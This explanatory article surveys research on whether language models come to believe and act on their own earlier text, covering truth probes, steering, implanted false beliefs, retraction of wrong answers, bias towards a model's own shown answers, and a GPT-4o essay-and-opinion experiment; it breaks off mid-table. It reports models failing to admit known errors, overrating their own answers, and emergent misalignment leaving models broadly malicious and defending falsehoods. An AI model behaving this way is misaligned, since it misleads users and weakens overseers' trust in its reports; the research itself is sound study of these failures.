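# When a language model's own repeated text becomes a belief it acts on

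## What it means for a model to believe something it wrote

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Each prediction takes all the earlier text as input, including what the model has already written in its answer. That text sometimes contains false claims about the world. Philosophers and computer scientists have started to investigate whether such a claim has no further effect or whether the model goes on to reason and act as if it were true. Telling these outcomes apart requires a definition of belief that applies to language models, and ways of measuring belief that do not depend on the model's own report.

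### How a model rereads its own text

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model generates text. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The activations pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms the result. The model uses the last layer's activations at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The software appends a likely token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

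Once a model writes a word, that word becomes input like any other. If the model has written "Texas" by mistake, it makes every later prediction with "Texas" as part of its input. Chat systems insert markers showing whose turn is whose, so a model can in principle tell its own words from the user's, but no marker shows which sentences were guesses.

Self-generated text, meaning text that the same model sampled earlier, can come back to it by three routes:

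- Context. The context is all the text a model can read while producing its next word, including the conversation so far. Reading it leaves the weights unchanged. (The weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model turns input into predictions.) Each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of the last one.
- Stored notes. Some systems let a model save text to a file, and software later places that text in the context of a new session. The weights still do not change. The claim survives because the file does.
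- Training data. Developers sometimes train a model on text that it wrote itself. Training adjusts the weights so that the text becomes more probable, and the adjusted weights then apply in every conversation, whether or not the text is in view.

Only training changes a model's weights, so a claim that returns through context or notes can influence the model only while the text is in its context window.

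### Operative belief

An operative belief is a claim that a model relies on when it reasons and acts, even when nobody has asked about it. Asserted content is the claims in a model's text, regardless of its internal states.

Some researchers doubt that a language model can have any beliefs, arguing that it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses the goal that shaped a system with the means the system uses. Evolution shaped humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth in many domains. On this view, experiments are needed to find out whether models also track the truth.

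Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran such an experiment on behaviour alone. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose outcome the model had to forecast. They asked 16 separate questions about each case, three for a probability in some form and thirteen for a decision, such as whether to order a medical test or take a bet. They assumed that one hidden number between 0 and 1 lay behind all 16 answers, and that the log-odds of each decision rose linearly with the log-odds of that number. For example, a model that acts on a degree of belief of 0.4 that a patient is ill should order the test if its instructions set the threshold at 33%. It should also accept a bet that wins two points if the patient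 is ill and loses one if not, because the break-even point is the same.

For highly capable models, a hidden number inferred from some of the answers ranked the remaining answers correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, a single question asking for a probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power, so asking directly is a reasonably good measure of belief. These results are good evidence that belief is a useful description of what capable models do. They cover only part of operative belief, because all 16 questions were about the unknown fact itself and none tested whether the belief affected a task about something else.

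Another of their results bears directly on self-generated text. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, and then sampled several probability estimates after each passage. The instructions for the passages did not ask the model to settle on a number. Even so, about half of the variation in the estimates for a given case went with which passage the model had written. The weights and the facts of the case were the same throughout. Only the model's own text differed. (The experiment included no passages by other writers, so it cannot show whether authorship made a difference.)

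A model's statements about its beliefs may be unreliable. Freedman and Toni (2026) tested this directly in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* by comparing the attribute that a model named as most important in a choice with the attribute that best explained its choices.

Role-play is the most familiar case in which what a model asserts differs from what it believes. Models can keep a character's view separate from the facts. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. The model answers "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world. The case is harder when the model plays Anna itself. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's openly available model, on 300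 in-character answers for each of 15 historical personas. The models took on the identity in 98.4% of answers. But when the researchers put one of the persona's false beliefs into the model's own turn (prefilling) and then objected that many experts disagree, the model stood by the claim only 14.2% of the time. For true claims that the persona would also have accepted, the figure was 64.9%, so a general readiness to back down does not explain the low figure.

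Some models score high on the same tests. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model broadly malicious. Those models defended their falsehoods 56% of the time and reasoned from them in later questions 82% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the personas.

Copying is easier to overlook than role-play. If a model's last six answers all began with "Yes", the pattern alone makes another "Yes" probable. A model that answers from a document may also be repeating the document's claims without believing them. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out that following a false passage is acceptable when the task is to answer from the passage, but not when the task is to be factually correct. To separate copying from belief, researchers have to change the task so that the earlier words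 no longer supply the answer.

### One false claim at five levels

Suppose that midway through an answer about metals, a model writes that aluminium melts at 460 °C. The true figure is about 660 °C. The model could relate to this claim in several ways.

| Level | What the model does | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Says it | Writes "aluminium melts at 460 °C" | The sentence may be a slip, a role or a copy |
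| Represents it as true | Its activations on the 460 °C sentence resemble those on true statements, and its activations on the 660 °C sentence resemble those on false ones | The representation may have no effect on behaviour |
| Uses it in an unrelated task | Asked for software to run a small foundry, it sets the furnace to 500 °C, at which the metal stays solid | The model may drop the claim when someone questions it |
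| Defends it | Told that handbooks give 660 °C, it argues for 460 °C | The earlier text is still in view and may be doing the work |
| Holds it in a fresh conversation | With none of the earlier text available, it still sets the furnace to 500 °C | How the claim got into the weights |

The furnace setting is the clearest sign of an operative belief, because nobody asked the model about melting points. The levels do not always come in order. For example, a persuasive prompt can get a false claim into a model's work without making the model defend the claim when challenged. Text in the context cannot produce the last level. A stored note can imitate it by putting the sentence back in the context, but if a researcher deletes the note, the furnace should go back to a sensible temperature. If the setting stays at 500 °C after the note is gone, the weights have changed.

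### Truth probes and steering

The second level in the table requires looking inside the model. A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, without the text itself, to separate statements the model treats as true from statements it treats as false. They run the model on a few hundred or a few thousand statements that are clearly true or clearly false, record the activations at the end of each statement in one chosen layer, and fit a logistic regression to the labels, which gives a list of weights *w* and an offset *b*. For new activations *h*, the score is *w·h + b*, and a high score counts as "true". Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements differ. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe of this kind on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model, that classified unambiguous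 statements with 94% accuracy.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained probes on layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B with 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They then tested the probes on questions about a false claim they had tried to implant, pairing each question with the false answer and the correct one. They counted the claim as believed where the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. In the aluminium case, the probe would have to misclassify both sentences. Sturgeon and colleagues instead put scores on a scale where 0 is the model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, and reported how far a claim moved. Scores for the personas' false beliefs rose by 0.05 under persona training, and scores for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 under emergent misalignment.

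A probe's reading depends on the layer and the format of the text. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on plain sentences and applied it to sentences in a chat format. It ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time at layer 56 of the Llama model, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Probing also requires access to activations, so researchers work mostly with models whose weights anyone can download.

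Steering tests whether the information a probe finds affects the model's behaviour. Researchers add a chosen direction *v* to the activations *h* while the model is running, so that *h* becomes *h + cv*, where *c* sets the strength of the push, and check whether behaviour changes. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model advising someone on what to take out in the rain. If a push towards "false" on the sentence that umbrellas keep people dry makes the model recommend a newspaper, the model was using that representation to give advice.

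The test is necessary because a probe can succeed on information that the model doesn't use. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives a clear example. The small model OLMo-2-1B had to predict sequences from a process with hidden states, and a probe could read the correct degree of belief about the hidden state from its activations. Yet replacing the activations entirely did not change the model's predictions as expected. By contrast, *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that steering along a belief direction changes whether a model takes back a wrong answer.

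### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues used behavioural and internal tests to measure what they call belief depth, the degree to which a claim functions like knowledge from ordinary training. Their running example is the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. Belief depth has three parts.

Generality means that the model uses the claim even where it matters only indirectly. To test this, the researchers asked a model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second language model then judged whether each response fitted the false temperature or the true one, and the researchers left out responses that didn't clearly fit either.

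A belief is robust if the model keeps it under pressure. To test this, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. In further tests, they gave the model more time to reason before it answered.

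The remaining part is internal representation, which Slocum and colleagues tested with the ordinary truth probe and a stricter one. For the stricter one, they implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in one model and trained probes to tell all false statements from all true ones, including the implanted claims. Each time, they left one subject out of the training and tested the probe on it. If even this probe cannot pick out an implanted falsehood, no single direction separates that falsehood from real knowledge. They used these tests mainly on claims implanted by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. Such claims are in the weights, so every test can start a new conversation. Text that returns through context needs a separate check for persistence.

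### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Belief depth measures how firmly a model holds one claim. Herrmann and Levinstein asked the more basic question of when an internal representation should count as a belief. They proposed four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. If it weren't, belief could hardly explain why models succeed at tasks. But a probe can score well without detecting truth. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann took probes that had scored over 80% on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and tested them on a set that included negated statements. The probes' accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, because they had found something other than truth that coincided with it in the original data.

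Coherence means that the representation is logically consistent and does not change with phrasing. A model that represents "seven is larger than two" as true should also represent "two is smaller than seven" as true and the negation of either as false. Researchers can check this without knowing the right answers, so it is useful for disputed questions. But many properties other than belief are also coherent, such as whether most Westerners believe a statement.

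Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, so a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein regarded this as a practical requirement. They saw some weak evidence that models don't meet it, because the direction for truth seemed to differ even between plain and negated statements about cities.

The use criterion requires that the model draw on the representation as a belief when it determines what to write. This criterion is the closest to operative belief and the hardest to test. A model trying to inform and a model trying to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but they would behave differently. An experimenter who does not know what the model is trying to do therefore cannot say exactly how its behavior should change when a belief changes.

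Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They trained probes on the main stream of activations that runs through the layers and on single attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism. Large models did well on accuracy, with strong sensitivity to truth. On use, steering along the probe directions reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate. Uniformity depended on the training data, and probes trained on diverse statements found directions that held across subjects. The results were most encouraging for the attention heads. These findings are considerably better than the results from 2024, which suggests that some of the early failures came from narrow training data. Moderate coherence is still a limitation for anyone who wants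 to use a single probe to tell whether a model believes a single claim.

### What else a truth probe might be tracking

True statements tend to be probable as text, to fit with the surrounding text, and to be the answers a questioner expects. A probe could track any of these properties instead of truth and still score well, and Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may do so.

Truth probes seem to respond to more than surface wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a comparison with a classifier that had access only to the words of a statement. After training on plain and negated statements about cities, this classifier scored 0.50, no better than chance, on negated statements about Spanish–English translation. Truth probes on Llama-2 models, trained and tested on the same kinds of statements, scored 0.96 and 0.99. It is harder to rule out that the probes track how likely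 a statement is as text rather than whether it is true, because a model's sense of what is probable draws on meaning and world knowledge, which the wording classifier lacked. Better evidence would come from popular misconceptions, which are likely as text but false, and from true statements that hardly anyone writes down.

A probe meant to detect truth can learn to detect the expected answer instead if its training data doesn't separate the two. If researchers fit a probe only on examples in which a model gives the answer its instructions prescribe, truth and the prescribed answer can each be predicted from the other, and more data of the same kind will not separate them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that this can happen even while the truth remains perfectly readable in the activations. After training on mixed contexts in which the coding of answers varied at random, the probe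 ranked true above false without error. This fix used a larger training set and labelled examples of the rival property, which researchers will not always have. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) takes a similar approach to role-play, training a probe on elementary facts together with answers that conflict with the instructions.

A model may represent an implanted claim differently from genuine knowledge without disbelieving it. When Slocum and colleagues examined one of their strict probes, they found that it responded partly to "normalness". Their artificial training documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have relied on this difference.

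The most convincing answer to the doubt is that probes and behaviour agree claim by claim. In the persona experiments, the models defended about 7% of claims whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak, at 0.21, but it held for 14 of the 15 personas. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the direction separating claims the persona would endorse from claims it would reject was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the probe was not simply detecting what the persona would say.

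This doubt matters most in long conversations, where probe readings on factual questions can reverse. A reversal could mean that the model now relies on a different claim, or only that the conversation has changed which answer is expected. A task that never mentions the subject would help distinguish the two. If the model now relies on 460 °C, the furnace setting should change too.

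## A short answer the model has just given

The smallest piece of a model's own text that could become a belief is a short answer, such as a name or the letter of a multiple-choice option. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yuqing Yang and Robin Jia let models keep writing after a wrong answer and counted how often the models took it back. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) either showed a model its earlier answer or hid it, then asked the model to choose again.

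### Wrong answers that the model could have caught

A model may stand by a wrong answer because it lacks the information to reject it. Yang and Jia therefore needed wrong answers that the model had the information to reject. They used questions with two conditions, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", because models often give answers that satisfy only one. If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where Hillary Clinton was born and what her profession was. A model that correctly gives Chicago as her birthplace has the information to reject its answer. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies to these checks showed that the answer failed one of the question's conditions.

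They built another set from questions that name a celebrity's lesser-known parent and ask for the celebrity. Models can often name Tom Cruise's mother but do much worse at naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, although the same fact answers both questions.

The researchers then put each question and answer back into a conversation, with the answer in the model's own turn, and let the model continue without asking it to check its work. They counted a retraction if the model immediately acknowledged that the answer was wrong or didn't meet the conditions, even if it offered no better answer. Llama 3.3 70B judged the continuations and agreed with human readers on 77 of 80 examples.

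The three small models rarely took back answers that they could recognise as wrong:

| Model | Wrong answers retracted, profession and birthplace | Wrong answers retracted, celebrity's child |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

Between 77% and 99% of the answers these models retracted were wrong. Larger models seem to retract more of their errors, since Llama 3.1 70B took back 53% of its wrong answers about professions and birthplaces. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length and often reject what they have just written. The low retraction rates therefore apply to models that answer straight away.

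### Momentary belief

A model that doesn't correct its own wrong answer might represent the answer as false, or it might represent it as true at that moment. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained truth probes on 2,400 short answers to trivia and science questions, half of them correct, and then applied the probes to the activations at the end of the model's own answers about politicians and celebrities.

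The probes were poor at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers it would later retract, even though their training data contained no retractions. The model tended to retract answers with low scores. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, though the probes predicted retraction less well there than in the smaller models.

Yang and Jia concluded that the probe was reading the model's judgment of whether its answer was correct, which they called its momentary belief. On ordinary trivia this judgment mostly agrees with the facts, so a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers can learn to detect it. On questions chosen because models get them wrong, the judgment often disagrees with the facts. General uncertainty does not explain the result. Three measures of it, including how often the model repeated an answer over five attempts,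 scored between 0.51 and 0.53 as predictors of retraction, where guessing scores 0.5.

A momentary belief can contradict the model's stored knowledge, which is what the same weights produce when someone asks for the fact directly. The question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" leads the model to retrieve her birthplace. The model can name her in answer to a question about New York politicians without retrieving it, and may never do so. If it doesn't, its activations right after the name can resemble those that follow a correct answer. Yang and Jia connected this gap to a known weakness of language models, which often store a fact but fail to use it for anything except direct recall.

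The word "momentary" is apt, because small changes in wording affect how often the model retracts an answer. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 46% of its wrong answers when the researchers asked "Can you name" a person with the required profession and birthplace, but 6% when they asked which person fitted and added "Just name one". Some of this difference probably has little to do with belief, since "Just name one" discourages the model from writing anything after the name. Even so, a retraction rate measured with one wording is a poor guide to how firmly a model holds a claim.

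### Steering the model's verdict

Yang and Jia then used steering to test whether this verdict affects behaviour. Their steering direction was the average activation after correct trivia answers minus the average after incorrect ones, and they applied it only at the last token of the model's answer. Steering towards "false" made each of the three small models retract more than 70% of its answers, while steering towards "true" brought retractions close to zero.

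The push towards "false" made models retract right answers as well as wrong ones. On the birthplace questions, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 93% of its wrong answers, but only about half of all its retractions were of wrong answers. Since the test set was split about evenly between right and wrong answers, the model must also have retracted roughly 87% of the right ones. Steering replaced the model's verdict rather than helping it find its errors, and the model acted on the replacement. Steering is therefore of little use as a remedy, but the result is good evidence that the verdict controls what the model does next.

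Yang and Jia found two ways it does so. One is by affecting whether the model stops writing after its answer. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B ended its reply immediately after the name in 74% of the birthplace examples. Steering it towards "true" raised this to 99%, and steering it towards "false" cut it to 0.2%. A model that keeps writing tends to add details such as where the person was born, which puts the fact that contradicts its answer into its context.

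The researchers got part of this effect without steering by adding the word "is" after the name, which made the model continue. Retraction of wrong birthplace answers rose from 26% to 57%. Other experiments have found that adding a single word can bring out a model's ability to correct errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often models miss errors in their own output that they can correct when the same errors come from outside. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%, but was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable commercial model. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), appending "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

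But early stopping can't be the whole explanation. Adding "is" had no effect on Llama on the celebrity questions, and Qwen2.5 7B still retracted very few answers even though it almost never stopped right after the name.

The other pathway runs through attention. Attention weights determine how much a later token draws on an earlier one, and value vectors determine what information it receives. Yang and Jia copied each separately from a steered run into an unsteered one, keeping the added "is". Copying the attention weights raised retraction of wrong birthplace answers only from 57% to 59%, while copying the value vectors raised it to 98%, about the same as full steering. Steering towards "false" therefore works mainly by changing the information later tokens receive from the name, and much less by increasing how much they draw on it.

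A small test on arithmetic gave weaker support. The researchers took 188 school mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B had got wrong and steered it at the tokens around the first incorrect one. In one problem, a download has to start again from the beginning after a computer restarts, but the model had calculated the time for only the remaining 60% of the file. After a push towards "false", it corrected the mistake and started again with the full 200 GB. Across all the problems, this push led to a correct final answer 38% of the time. But a push towards "true" also did so 18% of the time, so nearly half of the improvement may come from disturbing the calculation in any way.

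Fine-tuning gave better evidence. Yang and Jia trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow its answers with "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer", whichever was true. On new birthplace questions, the model then rejected 85% of its wrong answers. Without retraining, the original probes tracked correctness more closely than before, and the original steering direction still controlled which phrase the model wrote. Training seems to have made the model's verdict more accurate without changing how that verdict affects what the model writes.

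### Showing or hiding the first answer

Yang and Jia always left the model's answer in view. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested what happens when the answer is hidden.

Their main subject was Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. A typical question asked for the latitude of the town of Ban Pa Sak and offered 16.8 and 25.3 as options. After the model had answered, a new prompt repeated the exchange, with either the model's answer or "xx" in its place. The prompt then described advice from another language model and gave that adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten. The advice agreed with the model's answer, disagreed with it, or was itself replaced by "xx". Finally, the model made its choice again. (The adviser did not exist. The researchers made up its advice and its accuracy.)

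This gives 36 combinations, and Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in each. Replacing the model's answer with "xx" removes it completely. The experiment would be impossible with people, because they would remember their answer after the experimenter covered it up.

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was shown. When the advice was masked and the answer was shown, the model never changed it. Psychologists use the term choice-supportive bias for this tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues had tested 19 models for this bias with memory and evaluation tasks adapted from studies of people, but the new design is a cleaner test because it can hide the model's answer.

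The bias also appeared in larger models. With opposing advice, the rates were as follows:

| Model | Changed its mind, answer hidden | Changed its mind, answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% |

When the advice was masked, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of the answers hidden from it and only 0.7% of those it could see. It looks like an exception to the bias when the advice opposes its answer, because it followed that advice almost every time. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also showed the bias, so the bias is not limited to models that answer straight away.

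### Confidence and the ideal update

Kumaran and colleagues also measured the model's confidence in each option. Before a model writes "a" or "b", it computes a raw score *x* for each letter. They converted the scores into confidence with the formula

confidence in option *i* = exp(*xᵢ*/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*xⱼ*/τ)

where the sum runs over all the options. The constant τ controls how strongly a difference in scores affects confidence. The researchers set it to 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B, the value at which the model's confidence best matched its accuracy on 40,000 separate questions. For example, if "b" leads "a" by 4.6 points, the model's confidence in "b" is 0.80. Without the correction (τ = 1), it would be 0.99.

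Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on average, after allowing for the effect of the advice. This increase is hard to justify because the answer came from the same weights processing the same question, so it gave the model almost no new information about the town. When both the answer and the advice were hidden, the model's average confidence was almost exactly right. When the answer was visible again, the model was overconfident by 0.21.

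Advice, on the other hand, should change the model's confidence, and Bayes' rule gives the correct amount. Suppose the model has chosen B with confidence 0.80, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends A. If B is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.30. If A is correct, the adviser is right, which has a probability of 0.70. The new confidence in B should be

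(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

An ideal observer would lose some confidence but keep its answer. When its answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B reacted to opposing advice on average 2.58 times as strongly as it should under Bayes' rule. In this example, that ratio would lower its confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, and the model would switch answers. The ratio was 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o. All three models gave agreeing advice close to its proper weight.

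Gemma 3 12B's switching thresholds show the same overreaction. An ideal observer switches to the adviser's answer only if the adviser is more likely to be right than it is, so with an adviser that is 70% accurate, it should switch when its own confidence is below 0.70. Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 0.96. Even when the adviser was right only 50% of the time, which makes its advice worthless, Gemma usually kept its answer only when its confidence was above about 0.77.

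Confidence also predicts how well a model resists persuasion over several rounds of argument. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models that were eventually persuaded had usually started with lower confidence and lost more of it in each round.

When Gemma 3 12B could see its answer and received opposing advice, the visible answer made it too confident and the advice made it too doubtful. These errors partly cancelled out, so its average confidence was only 0.09 too high. Someone who looked at that condition alone could easily conclude that the model was weighing the evidence quite well.

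### Controls for copying and ownership

The simplest explanation of the bias is that the model copies the letter it sees. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues switched to a task that the model always gets right, choosing the even number from a pair. In some trials they replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it was still reading the question and not just copying a letter. The control is less convincing for the latitude questions, because a model that is unsure where a town is has much less reason to override the visible answer than one that can easily tell a number is odd.

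The researchers also tested whether the bias arises only because text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. They invented 400 towns and listed all their latitudes, so the model had everything it needed in the prompt. The bias remained: the model changed 17.2% of its answers when they were shown and 33.2% when they were hidden.

In the most striking control, the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model, and the bias disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues concluded that the bias came from a tendency to stay consistent with the model's own answers, not just from anchoring on any visible answer. However, the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, while the original prompt gave no such warning about the model's own answer. The bias may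 have disappeared partly because the warning led the model to give the answer less weight. A fair test would attach the same warning to both answers.

### Belief or consistency with visible text

A model's later answer can agree with an earlier one without the model holding any belief about the world. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them they had secretly chosen number 8. When asked what they had chosen, the models gave number 8 about 99.9% of the probability. In further tests, the researchers let a model pick an option at random and put the pick into the conversation, and the model's explanations followed that pick. No option was true or false, so the models only had to stay consistent with the text.

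Kumaran and colleagues' main experiment cannot easily rule out this kind of consistency. They measure confidence as the probability that the model will write a particular letter, so anything that makes the model more likely to repeat its letter counts as greater confidence, whether or not its estimate of the town's latitude has changed. The even-number task rules out blind copying, but not a weaker tendency to repeat the visible letter. The experiment does show that the effect depends on the text being there. When the answer and advice were hidden, the model's confidence went back to matching its accuracy.

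A better measure is to ask the model to judge the answer rather than repeat it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed an answer to a multiple-choice question in either the model's own turn or the user's, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Six open models rated the same answer as more likely to be correct when it appeared in their own turn. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked. A tendency to repeat the answer's letter can't explain this, because the models had to reply with "true", a percentage or a phrase such as "very high".

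This result is also the closest available to a repetition on recent models. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points. Nobody appears to have repeated either the retraction experiment or the shown-or-hidden experiment on a model released in 2026, so it isn't known how large these effects are in the strongest current systems. (Models also tend to rate their own longer work leniently, which raises the separate question of whether it matters who really wrote the text.)

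Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time, including ones it would never have chosen. Only one option can be correct, so the four confidence scores should add up to 100%. With the answers in the model's turn, the total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method. A model that treats each of four incompatible answers as probably right once that answer appears in its own turn does not have a stable belief about the question, because its judgement depends on the text in front of it. This fails Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion.

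Yang and Jia come closer to showing belief, because they read the model's internal states and tested whether those states matter. The direction they found came from unrelated trivia, but it also controlled retraction on questions about politicians and celebrities. As with other truth probes, the direction may track likelihood rather than belief, because GPT-4-turbo wrote the incorrect answers in the training data and the tested model may have found them less likely.

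To retract an answer, a model must not only believe the answer is wrong but also say so. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, using the same procedure and rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but they admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. When the researchers inserted the paragraph break that had come before such admissions in training, the models admitted failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that a checker had found the attempt wrong did not make them more consistent. A model's failure to admit a mistake is therefore weak evidence that it believes the mistake, and Yang and Jia's case depends much more on the probes and steering than on the low retraction rates.

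Neither experiment tested whether the model would use its answer in a different task. Gemma could have been more likely to repeat that Ban Pa Sak lies at 25.3 degrees and still have used the correct latitude to calculate the length of the town's shortest day. Asking for that calculation, with the earlier answer shown in some trials and hidden in others, would directly test whether Gemma had formed a belief it acts on. It would also distinguish a belief about the town from the tendency to repeat a mistake, which can build up over many turns of a task.

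## An essay written on request and the opinion given afterwards

Unlike a short answer, an essay may not be the model's own attempt to get something right, because people often ask models to argue for one side of a question. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for an essay praising or attacking Vladimir Putin, told it to disregard the essay, and then asked for its opinion of him. They copied the design from a classic experiment on people.

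### The experiment on people

In 1959 the psychologists Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants do the dull task of turning pegs on a board, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports how participants then rated the task on a scale from −5 to +5. Those paid $1 came closest to believing what they had said, with a rating of 1.35, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20 and −0.45 for those who had not told the lie.

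Later experiments asked people to write an essay instead of telling a lie, and gave them a choice instead of a payment. In *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, researchers told students that enough people had already argued against a proposition and asked them to "freely write an essay in favor". People who feel that they chose to write such an essay tend to move towards its position, while those ordered to write it move much less, or not at all.

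Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they have done conflicts with what they believe. Changing the belief relieves the discomfort. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which does not rely on discomfort, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, so someone who freely wrote in favour of a policy concludes that they must partly agree with it. Under either theory, people who were ordered to write have another explanation for what they wrote.

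### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

In October 2024, Lehr and colleagues held 150 separate conversations with GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website, with its memory feature switched off. GPT-4o wrote 50 favourable essays, 50 hostile ones, and 50 control essays about the normal distribution in statistics. To get a favourable essay, the researchers told GPT-4o it could "freely choose" a side, but that they already had a few hostile essays and needed more favourable ones. To get a hostile essay, they gave it the same choice but said they already had a few favourable essays and needed more hostile ones.

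The researchers then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated and asked for its "true perceptions" of Putin, based on its broad knowledge and not on the essay. They hoped this would keep it from matching its answers to the opinion they seemed to hold. GPT-4o rated Putin from 1 to 7 on his leadership, impact on Russia, economic policies and vision. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no rating could influence another. In pilot tests, GPT-4o's ratings had varied between days and accounts, so the researchers always ran one conversation of each kind together.

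They combined the four ratings on a scale where 0 is the average over all conversations and each unit is one standard deviation. The average was 1.04 after favourable essays, 0.00 after control essays and −1.03 after hostile ones. They also reported Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. It was 2.16 between favourable and control essays, 1.80 between hostile and control essays, and 3.78 between favourable and hostile essays.

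These values are far larger than those in studies of people, as Lehr and colleagues pointed out, but the comparison is misleading because less variation in opinion makes *d* larger. People start with many different opinions of Putin, whereas 50 conversations with one model all start from nearly the same place. Bose (2026) met a related problem in another experiment, in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, because repeated answers from one model are much more uniform than answers from any human sample.

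The second experiment had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half used the free-choice wording again. In the other half, the researchers told GPT-4o which essay it "must" write and added "I insist". The table gives the average rating of Putin in each condition, with *d* relative to the matching control.

| Essay | Under orders | With apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
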